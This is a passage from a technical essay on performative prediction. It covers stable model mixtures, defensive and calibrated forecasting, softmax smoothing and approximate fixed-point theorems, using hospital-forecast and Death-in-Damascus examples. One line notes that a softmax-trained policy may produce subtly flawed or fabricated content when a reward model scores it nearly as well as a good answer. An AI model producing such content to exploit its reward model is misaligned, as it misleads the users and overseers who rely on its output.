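With convex losses, the regret bound for gradient descent implies that a number of deployments proportional to 1/ε² is enough to reach a gap of ε. Farina and Perdomo point out that deployments can be scarcer than data. A large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their follow-up gives a method that needs only about d·log(1/ε) deployments, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters.

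1. Deploy a model θ from the middle of the region still under consideration, and use the resulting data to estimate the average gradient g of the loss at θ.
2. Discard every φ for which g · (φ − θ) is positive. By convexity, such a φ cannot beat θ on the data from θ, apart from errors in the estimate.
3. Repeat until the remaining region is very small. Every possible rival then fails to beat at least one of the deployed models by more than a small margin on that model's data.
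4. Calculate, without further deployments, how often to draw each of these models so that no rival beats the mixture by more than ε.

For tolerances below roughly 1/d, they prove that every method needs a number of deployments proportional to d·log(1/ε) in the worst case, so their method is close to the best possible. But under this bound, a network with a billion parameters would need at least billions of deployments, even if its loss were convex. The bound for gradient descent does not involve d directly, so it may be more useful for large models.

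### Turning a mixture into one model

When feedback is weak, a company can replace some stable mixtures by their mean. Let g(θ) be the average gradient of the loss at θ on the data that θ produces. Farina and Perdomo require the average of g(θ) · (θ − φ) over the mixture to be at most α for every φ. For convex losses, this average is at least as large as the advantage of φ, so the mixture is stable to within α. If ρ is at most 1, the mean of a mixture that meets this condition is a single model that is also stable to within α. This gives the first method for finding a stable model from finite data when ρ = 1, where ordinary retraining can alternate forever.

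A mixture can be stable even when most of its draws are as far as possible from the only stable model. Suppose that a model θ is between 0 and 1, deploying it produces the data point 2θ/3, and the loss is half the squared error. Here ρ is ⅔, so retraining converges to the only stable model, which is 0. Yet Farina and Perdomo show that drawing 0 a quarter of the time and 1 three quarters of the time is an exactly stable mixture. The mixture's mean, ¾, is not stable, because deploying it produces the data point ½.

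Using the mean does not help when the response jumps. In the threshold example, the mean of ½ and 0.51 is 0.505, which always produces the outcome 0. Its loss is about 0.255, whereas a prediction of 0 would have matched that outcome exactly.

### Calibrated forecasts

Forecasters have long used randomisation for a similar purpose. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) recounts work from the 1980s by Philip Dawid and David Oakes showing that no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated against every possible sequence of weather. As in the hospital example, the outcome can contradict every forecast, for instance if it rains exactly on the days when the forecast is below 50%.

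Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated to within any tolerance, for any sequence of weather. In a simple method from Foster and Hart, the forecaster chooses from a grid of forecasts, such as the whole percentages. For each forecast x, the forecaster keeps a tally of the number of rainy days that followed it minus the number expected if x were right. If some tally is zero, the forecaster announces that x. Otherwise there are two neighbouring forecasts, the lower with a positive tally and the higher with a negative one, because the tally cannot be negative at 0% or positive at 100%. The forecaster picks between these two at random, with probabilities that make the expected tally of the chosen forecast zero. The new error then adds almost nothing, on average, to the accumulated errors.

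The weather may depend on the forecaster's method and past forecasts, but not on today's draw. Public forecasts do not meet this condition, because people read them before acting. In the hospital example, a shortage follows 80% of the forecasts of 0.5 and 20% of those of 0.51, no matter how the agency randomises.

Foster and Hart weaken the test to handle an audience that sees the forecast. They pool nearby forecasts, such as 50% and 51%, with weights that vary continuously, instead of keeping a separate record for each. A forecaster can pass this test without randomising, even if an opponent chooses the outcome after reading the forecast.

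*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) explains how to do this for yes-or-no events, using a method from *Defensive forecasting* by Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer. For each possible forecast p, let S(p) be the sum of past errors, outcome minus forecast, with more weight on errors made at forecasts close to p. If S(1) is at least zero, the forecaster announces 1. If S(0) is at most zero, it announces 0. Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and since S is continuous, the forecaster can find and announce a point where it is zero. Whatever the outcome, the new error never has the same sign as S at the announced forecast, so the average error on the test shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts.

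This is the same crossing argument that proves a continuous response has a true forecast, but here the continuous function is the forecaster's own record of errors. The designer of the test has to make this function continuous, while the public can respond in any way. In *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, Vovk (2007) uses the method to compete with experts who change their advice after seeing the forecast, assuming they react continuously to it.

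With more than two outcomes, a deterministic forecaster must find a fixed point of a continuous map in each period, which Foster and Hart describe as essentially a PPAD problem. A forecaster that randomises and keeps its draw hidden needs only linear programming to achieve calibration.

None of this requires knowledge of the future. If the only test is whether the average forecast matches the average outcome, Perdomo and Recht's rule amounts to forecasting the previous outcome. After T rounds the two averages differ by at most 1/T, whatever the outcomes were.

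### Randomising the hospital forecast

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, turns these methods into a single randomised forecaster. He runs one of them for n rounds, keeps the n forecasting rules it used, and draws one at random for each new person. Let x be what the forecaster knows about that person, p the forecast and y the outcome. For any finite list of tests c(x, p) that are continuous in p, the average of c(x, p)·(y − p) shrinks like 1/√n. This holds however the forecast affects the outcome, as long as the forecast does not affect x.

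For a jump like the city's, Perdomo randomises between a forecast at the threshold and one just above it. For example, the health agency could announce 0.50 and 0.51 equally often.

| Forecast | Chance of a shortage | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 too low |
| 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.31 too high |
| Average: 0.505 | 0.50 | 0.005 too high |

A continuous test gives nearly the same weight to the two forecasts, so their errors almost cancel, and the overall error shrinks to zero as the higher forecast approaches 0.50. Before the draw, the chance of a shortage is one half, much as a program that contradicts a reflective oracle outputs 1 with probability one half. But the city reads the forecast after the draw, when the chance is 0.8 or 0.2. Anyone who keeps separate records for the two forecasts will find that each is wrong by about 0.3.

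The expected squared error is about 0.25, the same as the variance of the outcome, so the forecasts explain none of the variation. An observer who noticed the pattern could read "0.50" as 0.8 and "0.51" as 0.2 and reduce the error to 0.16. If the city learned to read the forecasts this way, its response would change and the pattern would disappear.

Perdomo gives a more extreme case. Suppose an event has probability p + 0.01 when the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 when it is higher. A forecaster that randomises between 0.5 and a value just above it passes every continuous test of calibration, but its squared error is about 0.25, which is about as bad as any forecaster can do in this example. A forecaster that always announces 0 makes the probability 0.01, so it is always off by 0.01, but its squared error is only 0.01.

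### Where a mixture can replace a single model

Randomising removes the need for continuity only if the world responds to the model drawn rather than to the mixture. Suppose that people in the threshold example can see the mixture's probabilities, and that the outcome is 1 if the average model is at most ½ and 0 otherwise. If the average is at most ½, the mixture has a loss of at least ¼, whereas always predicting 1 would have had no loss on the same outcome. The same argument applies above ½, with 0 as the better prediction, so every mixture has a gap of at least ¼ between its loss and that of the best fixed prediction.

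An argument that retraining will not run away can rely on a mixture if the loss is convex and the company keeps randomising. The company also has to judge the mixture on data from many draws, because in the threshold example, refitting to data from one draw restarts the alternation between 0 and 1. Farina and Perdomo suggest that Wisconsin could draw a model separately for each pupil, which would provide data from many draws in a single year. Two identical pupils might then get different labels, and only one of them might get extra help.

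Safety arguments often concern the worst thing a deployed system might do, but a stable mixture limits only the average loss. The mixture of the first 100 models in the threshold example still deploys 0 or 1 in 2% of draws, and both are always wrong. A developer who had tested one model for dangerous behaviour would also have to test every other model in the mixture.

This substitute does not work for arguments that require an honest oracle, because readers rely on the particular answer they receive, and the agency's forecast is misleading every winter even though its forecasts are accurate on average.

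When an agent's environment responds to its policy, whether randomising helps depends on what the agent knows. Suppose a man can stay in Damascus or flee to another city, and Death waits in Damascus if the man's probability of staying is at least ½, and in the other city otherwise. No policy is then ratifiable. Now suppose the man draws one of two policies with equal probability, staying with probability 0.50 or 0.49, and Death sees which one he drew. Death is in each city half the time. The man's average utility is 4.95, and no fixed policy would have earned more than 5 against the same movements by Death, so a developer comparing policies on pooled records would find almost nothing to improve. But if the man knows that he drew 0.50, he can infer that Death is in Damascus, and he will want to flee with certainty.

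## Smoothing the response and accepting an approximate fixed point

Randomising over forecasts does not remove the jump in the public's response. A designer can also try to make the response gradual, so that an exact fixed point exists, or keep the jump and accept an approximate fixed point.

To smooth the hospital forecast, we can replace its jump at 0.5 with the curve

R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6/(1 + e^(k(p − 0.5))),

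where a larger k makes the fall steeper. Such a curve might describe a city whose hospitals each start to prepare at a slightly different forecast. At p = 0.5 the exponential equals 1, so R(0.5) = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A forecast of 0.5 is therefore true for every k, even when the curve is so steep that nobody could tell it from the original jump.

Reaching that forecast is harder. The curve is steepest at 0.5, where its slope is −0.15k. If the agency each year publishes the probability that its last forecast produced, its forecasts converge only when 0.15k is below 1, or k is below about 6.7. It can do better by moving only a fraction s of the way towards that probability. Near 0.5, each update then multiplies the error by 1 − s(1 + 0.15k).

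| k | Slope at 0.5 | Full updates | Partial updates converge for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.75 | Converge | Any s up to 1 |
| 10 | −1.5 | Alternate between 0.24 and 0.76 | s below 0.8 |
| 40 | −6 | Alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 | s below 2/7 |
| 2,000 | −300 | Alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 | s below 2/301 |

For k = 40, the factor is 1 − 7s. With s = 0.1, forecasts that start at 0.51 move to 0.5031, 0.5009 and then 0.5003. With s = 0.3, just above the limit of 2/7, the forecasts end up alternating between 0.479 and 0.521, and each is wrong by 0.14.

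Any amount of smoothing produces a fixed point, but convergence requires either a lot of smoothing or many small updates. At k = 2,000, the step that works best near the fixed point is 1/301. An agency that started at 0.8 and updated once a year with that step would take about two centuries to fall to 0.5. It would also need to know the steepness in advance to choose the step, and it would have to estimate the probability of a shortage by observing only whether one happened each winter.

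The agency could itself smooth the response by adding noise to its forecasts. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) proves that averaging any bounded function over uniform noise between −σ and σ limits its slope to a multiple of 1/σ. For the original jump, the slope becomes −0.3/σ near the threshold, so noise of up to five percentage points has the same effect as k = 40. But as with the randomised forecasts, the city sees the forecast after the noise is added, so only the average over the noise is right.

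### Smoothing the learner's choices

Designers usually have more control over how a learner chooses than over how the world responds. They can smooth the learner's choices with the softmax rule, whose temperature is now written τ. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) defined a quantal response equilibrium as a fixed point at which all players choose by a noisy rule of this kind and expect the others to do the same. They proved that such an equilibrium exists, and that with softmax choice the equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the errors shrink to zero. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) notes that in two-player zero-sum games the equilibrium is unique at every positive temperature.

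We can see the drawback of smoothing in the version of Death in Damascus where the man gets a reward of 5 for fleeing even if Death is waiting in Aleppo. If he stays with probability p and Death predicts his choice by sampling from the same probabilities, his expected reward is 10(1 − p) for staying and 5 + 5p for fleeing. A softmax response with temperature τ stays with probability 1/(1 + e^((15p − 5)/τ)).

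| Temperature | Probability of staying at the fixed point | Average reward | Slope of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.338 | 6.67 | −34 |
| 1 | 0.369 | 6.65 | −3.5 |
| 4 | 0.420 | 6.55 | −0.9 |
| 20 | 0.474 | 6.37 | −0.2 |

The best policy stays one third of the time and earns a reward of 6.67. Repeated replies converge at temperatures of 4 and 20, but lose about 2% and 4% of the reward, respectively.

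Smoothing the agent's response does not create a fixed point if Death applies a threshold. With the original prizes and a threshold of ½, a softmax agent responds to any p below ½ by staying with probability above ½, and to any other p by staying with probability below ½. This holds at every temperature. At τ = 100 the two probabilities are 0.525 and 0.475, so the even mix is nearly fixed, but an agent at that temperature hardly distinguishes between certain death and certain survival.

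When several agents adapt to one another, the temperature that guarantees convergence can be very high. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses quantal response equilibria to coordinate teams of language models, which may otherwise switch back and forth between different ways of dividing up a task. It proves that repeated softmax replies converge to a unique equilibrium if every agent's temperature exceeds NC/2, where N is the number of agents and C limits how strongly one agent's expected rewards depend on the others' policies. For two agents with rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, the paper's general bound on C is 110, so temperatures above 110 guarantee convergence. At a temperature of 110, an agent choosing between an action with a total reward of 10, the maximum possible, and one with a total reward of 0 would pick the better action only about 52% of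 the time.

Xie and colleagues also prove that the equilibrium is unique under a weaker condition, based on how strongly the agents affect each other. They say that even this condition can be too cautious for language models, and they use it mainly as a guide to design. Their two methods beat comparable ones by 4.3 and 8.5 percentage points on average on reasoning and planning benchmarks. These gains are evidence that the methods are useful, but they don't establish that the trained teams have only one equilibrium.

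A unique equilibrium may also be worse than one that the smoothing removed. In the coordination game where matching on a pays 2 and matching on b pays 1, a softmax agent at τ = 1 has a single fixed point, where it chooses a with 80% probability. It earns 1.33 on average there, while always choosing a would earn 2.

Smoothing also removes the jumps that occur when a small change in reward breaks a tie between actions. Xu proves that if training adds an entropy bonus with weight τ, and two reward functions differ by at most r, then in every state the optimal policies' probabilities for any set of actions differ by at most

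r/(2τ(1 − γ)),

where γ is the discount factor. As without the bonus, the values of actions differ by at most r/(1 − γ), and softmax turns a difference of v in those values into a difference of at most v/(2τ) in probability. At γ = 0.99 and τ = 1, a reward change of 0.0002 shifts the policy by at most one percentage point. At τ = 0.01 the bound is 100 points, so it rules out nothing.

The theorem covers the step from rewards to policy, but in a feedback loop the rewards must also respond continuously to the policy. If the transition probabilities stay fixed and a policy change of size x changes rewards by at most Lx, the whole loop is a contraction when the temperature τ exceeds L/(2(1 − γ)). With L = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 5.

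The reward lost to the entropy bonus depends on the number of actions and the gaps in reward between them. When one of two actions is better by g, a softmax policy with temperature τ loses g/(1 + e^(g/τ)) on average, which is never more than 0.28τ. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that the loss shrinks exponentially in 1/τ, at a rate that depends on the problem. But if a model chooses among 100,000 tokens and one is better than all the others by 1, a temperature of 0.1 gives that token a probability of only 18%. Penalising distance from a pretrained model, instead of rewarding entropy, avoids this if the pretrained model already gives most bad tokens very low probabilities. Xu adds that a softmax policy may often produce subtly flawed or fabricated content if the reward model scores such content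 almost as highly as a good answer.

Smoothing, like a penalty in ordinary retraining, may produce a policy that is stable only for the altered objective. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) shows that, for a class of performative reinforcement learning problems, some penalty weight makes retraining converge to a policy that is approximately stable for the original rewards. The error bound approaches zero as the environment's response to the policy approaches zero, but it contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

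Economists have fitted quantal response equilibria to many experiments with human players. These fits do not show that people respond smoothly, because Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved that the general model can fit any distribution of behaviour in any such game, even under strong restrictions on the errors. The model is testable only with further assumptions, such as a specific form for the errors.

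### Points that are nearly fixed

Even if the jump cannot be smoothed away, some point is fixed to within roughly the size of the jump. Suppose f maps a compact convex set to itself, and every point of the set has a neighbourhood in which the outputs of f are at most ε apart. Victor Klee proved in 1961 that, for any ε′ > ε, f moves some point by at most ε′. If f is continuous, ε can be as small as we like, so there are points that f moves by as little as we like.

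Adams and Frick (2025) found the best possible bound for balls in every finite dimension in *An optimal Brouwer's fixed point theorem for discontinuous functions*. In one dimension, the bound is half the jump. Suppose that every forecast is wrong by more than some e. A forecast of 0 must then be too low and a forecast of 1 too high. Every forecast in between is also either too low or too high, so some forecasts of opposite kinds are arbitrarily close together. The one that is too low leads to a probability more than e above it, and the one that is too high leads to a probability more than e below it, so the response jumps by at least 2e.

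The original hospital example has a jump of 0.6, so by the theorem, some forecast is wrong by at most about 0.3. The best forecast, 0.5, is wrong by exactly 0.3. Adams and Frick use the same kind of step function to show that no better general bound is possible. The smallest possible error can still be lower in a particular case. If the city's threshold were 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 would be wrong by only 0.1.

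In higher dimensions the proof resembles Kakutani's. Averaging f over nearby points gives a continuous map, which has a fixed point y by Brouwer's theorem. This y is a weighted average of values of f at points close to y, and those values are at most about ε apart. By Jung's theorem, one of them is within a certain fraction of ε from y, where the fraction depends only on the dimension, so f moves the corresponding point by at most slightly more than that distance. The fraction is 0.5 in one dimension, 0.58 in two and 0.61 in three, and it never exceeds 0.71, so the bound hardly worsens as a model gains parameters.

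The earlier election with three candidates has no honest forecast, but some forecasts are almost honest. If the oracle gives Ann 50.1%, Bea 49.9% and Cleo nothing, it ranks Ann first, so Ann and Bea each win with probability ½ and the forecast is off by a tenth of a percentage point. If voters instead always rejected the leader and split evenly between her rivals, the best forecast would be one third for each candidate, and the true probabilities would then be 0, ½ and ½.

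Whether an approximate fixed point is good enough depends on how the argument uses it. An error of half a percentage point in a public forecast is usually harmless, and if a city's response never jumps by more than one point, some forecast is guaranteed to be accurate to within about half a point. An error of 30 points would mislead anyone deciding whether to hire nurses.

Small errors can grow under repeated retraining. If the retraining map stretches distances by at most a factor K, and the first round moves the model by e, then n rounds move it by at most e(1 + K + … + Kⁿ⁻¹). When K is below 1, the total stays below e/(1 − K). With K = 6 and e = 0.001, this bound is 0.043 after three rounds and 0.26 after four. An approximately stable model may therefore suit a developer who deploys it once and freezes it, but not one who keeps retraining.

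Klee's theorem also bounds the distance between strategies, while arguments about games usually concern payoffs. When Death applies a threshold, the even mix is halfway between the two cities, and the best reply to it is to choose one city with certainty. The distance between the mix and that reply is as small as the theorem guarantees, yet whichever city Death picks, the man can raise his expected utility from 5 to 10. In the debate theorem that allowed a gain of about two billionths, a bound on the distance between strategies would be useful only with a very tight limit on how fast payoffs change with strategy.

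### Whether a physical response can jump

One could object that none of this matters because real responses never jump. Arntzenius argued along these lines about predictors, and Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, made the case for decisions in general. An ass starts at or between two bales of hay, at positions 0 and 1, and stays put if it starts at either bale. Lamport argues that, by the laws of physics, its position after any fixed time varies continuously with its starting position. So however long that time is, some starting positions leave the ass between the bales. In general, nobody can make a discrete decision from a continuous range of inputs within a bounded time. Random vibrations make it hard to starve the ass on purpose, but they do not introduce a discontinuity.

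Computable analysis, which studies computation with real numbers, leads to a similar conclusion. A program that receives a real number as a series of increasingly accurate approximations must produce an approximate output after reading finitely many of them. All inputs that share those approximations then get nearly the same output, so every function such a program can compute is continuous. No program can compute the original hospital response in this way, because with an input of exactly 0.5 it might read approximations forever without determining whether the number is above the threshold.

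These arguments do not apply if the city reads the forecast as digits. Lamport points out that digital computers normally avoid the problem because their inputs are discontinuous, since the voltage in a memory register lies in one of two separate ranges when the computer reads it. An official can likewise tell "0.50" from "0.51" without hesitation. Brouwer's theorem still does not apply, because a finite list of forecasts is not convex.

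Even when the input varies continuously, the response may be extremely steep. Lamport notes that in a well-designed circuit the probability of remaining undecided falls exponentially with the time allowed. If a circuit doubles the difference between its input and the threshold every nanosecond, the range of undecided inputs becomes about a trillion times narrower in 40 nanoseconds. If the city decided in this way, the only true forecast would lie within that range, and it would be true only because the city had not reached a decision.

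Such a fixed point is hard to maintain. Even at the comparatively gentle k = 2,000, a forecast of 0.501 instead of 0.5 lowers the probability of a shortage to 0.27. If the city's threshold drifts up to 0.51, a new true forecast exists just below 0.51, but the old forecast of 0.5 now leads to a probability of 0.8. The agency would have to track the threshold to within a small fraction of a percentage point to stay accurate.

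A fixed point is also hard to find, especially in many dimensions. *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem* (Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues, 2012) shows that knowing a limit on the slope does not make an exact fixed point any easier to compute if that limit is above 1. Approximate fixed points are computable, but finding one may take too long. The lower bound that Anagnostides and colleagues gave for algorithms that learn only from trials comes from a 1989 result of Hirsch and colleagues, which also accounts for steepness. For a map T in d dimensions, the worst-case number of trials grows at least like L^(d−2), where L bounds the slope of T(x) − x. With ten parameters, increasing L tenfold multiplies this lower bound by 100 million.
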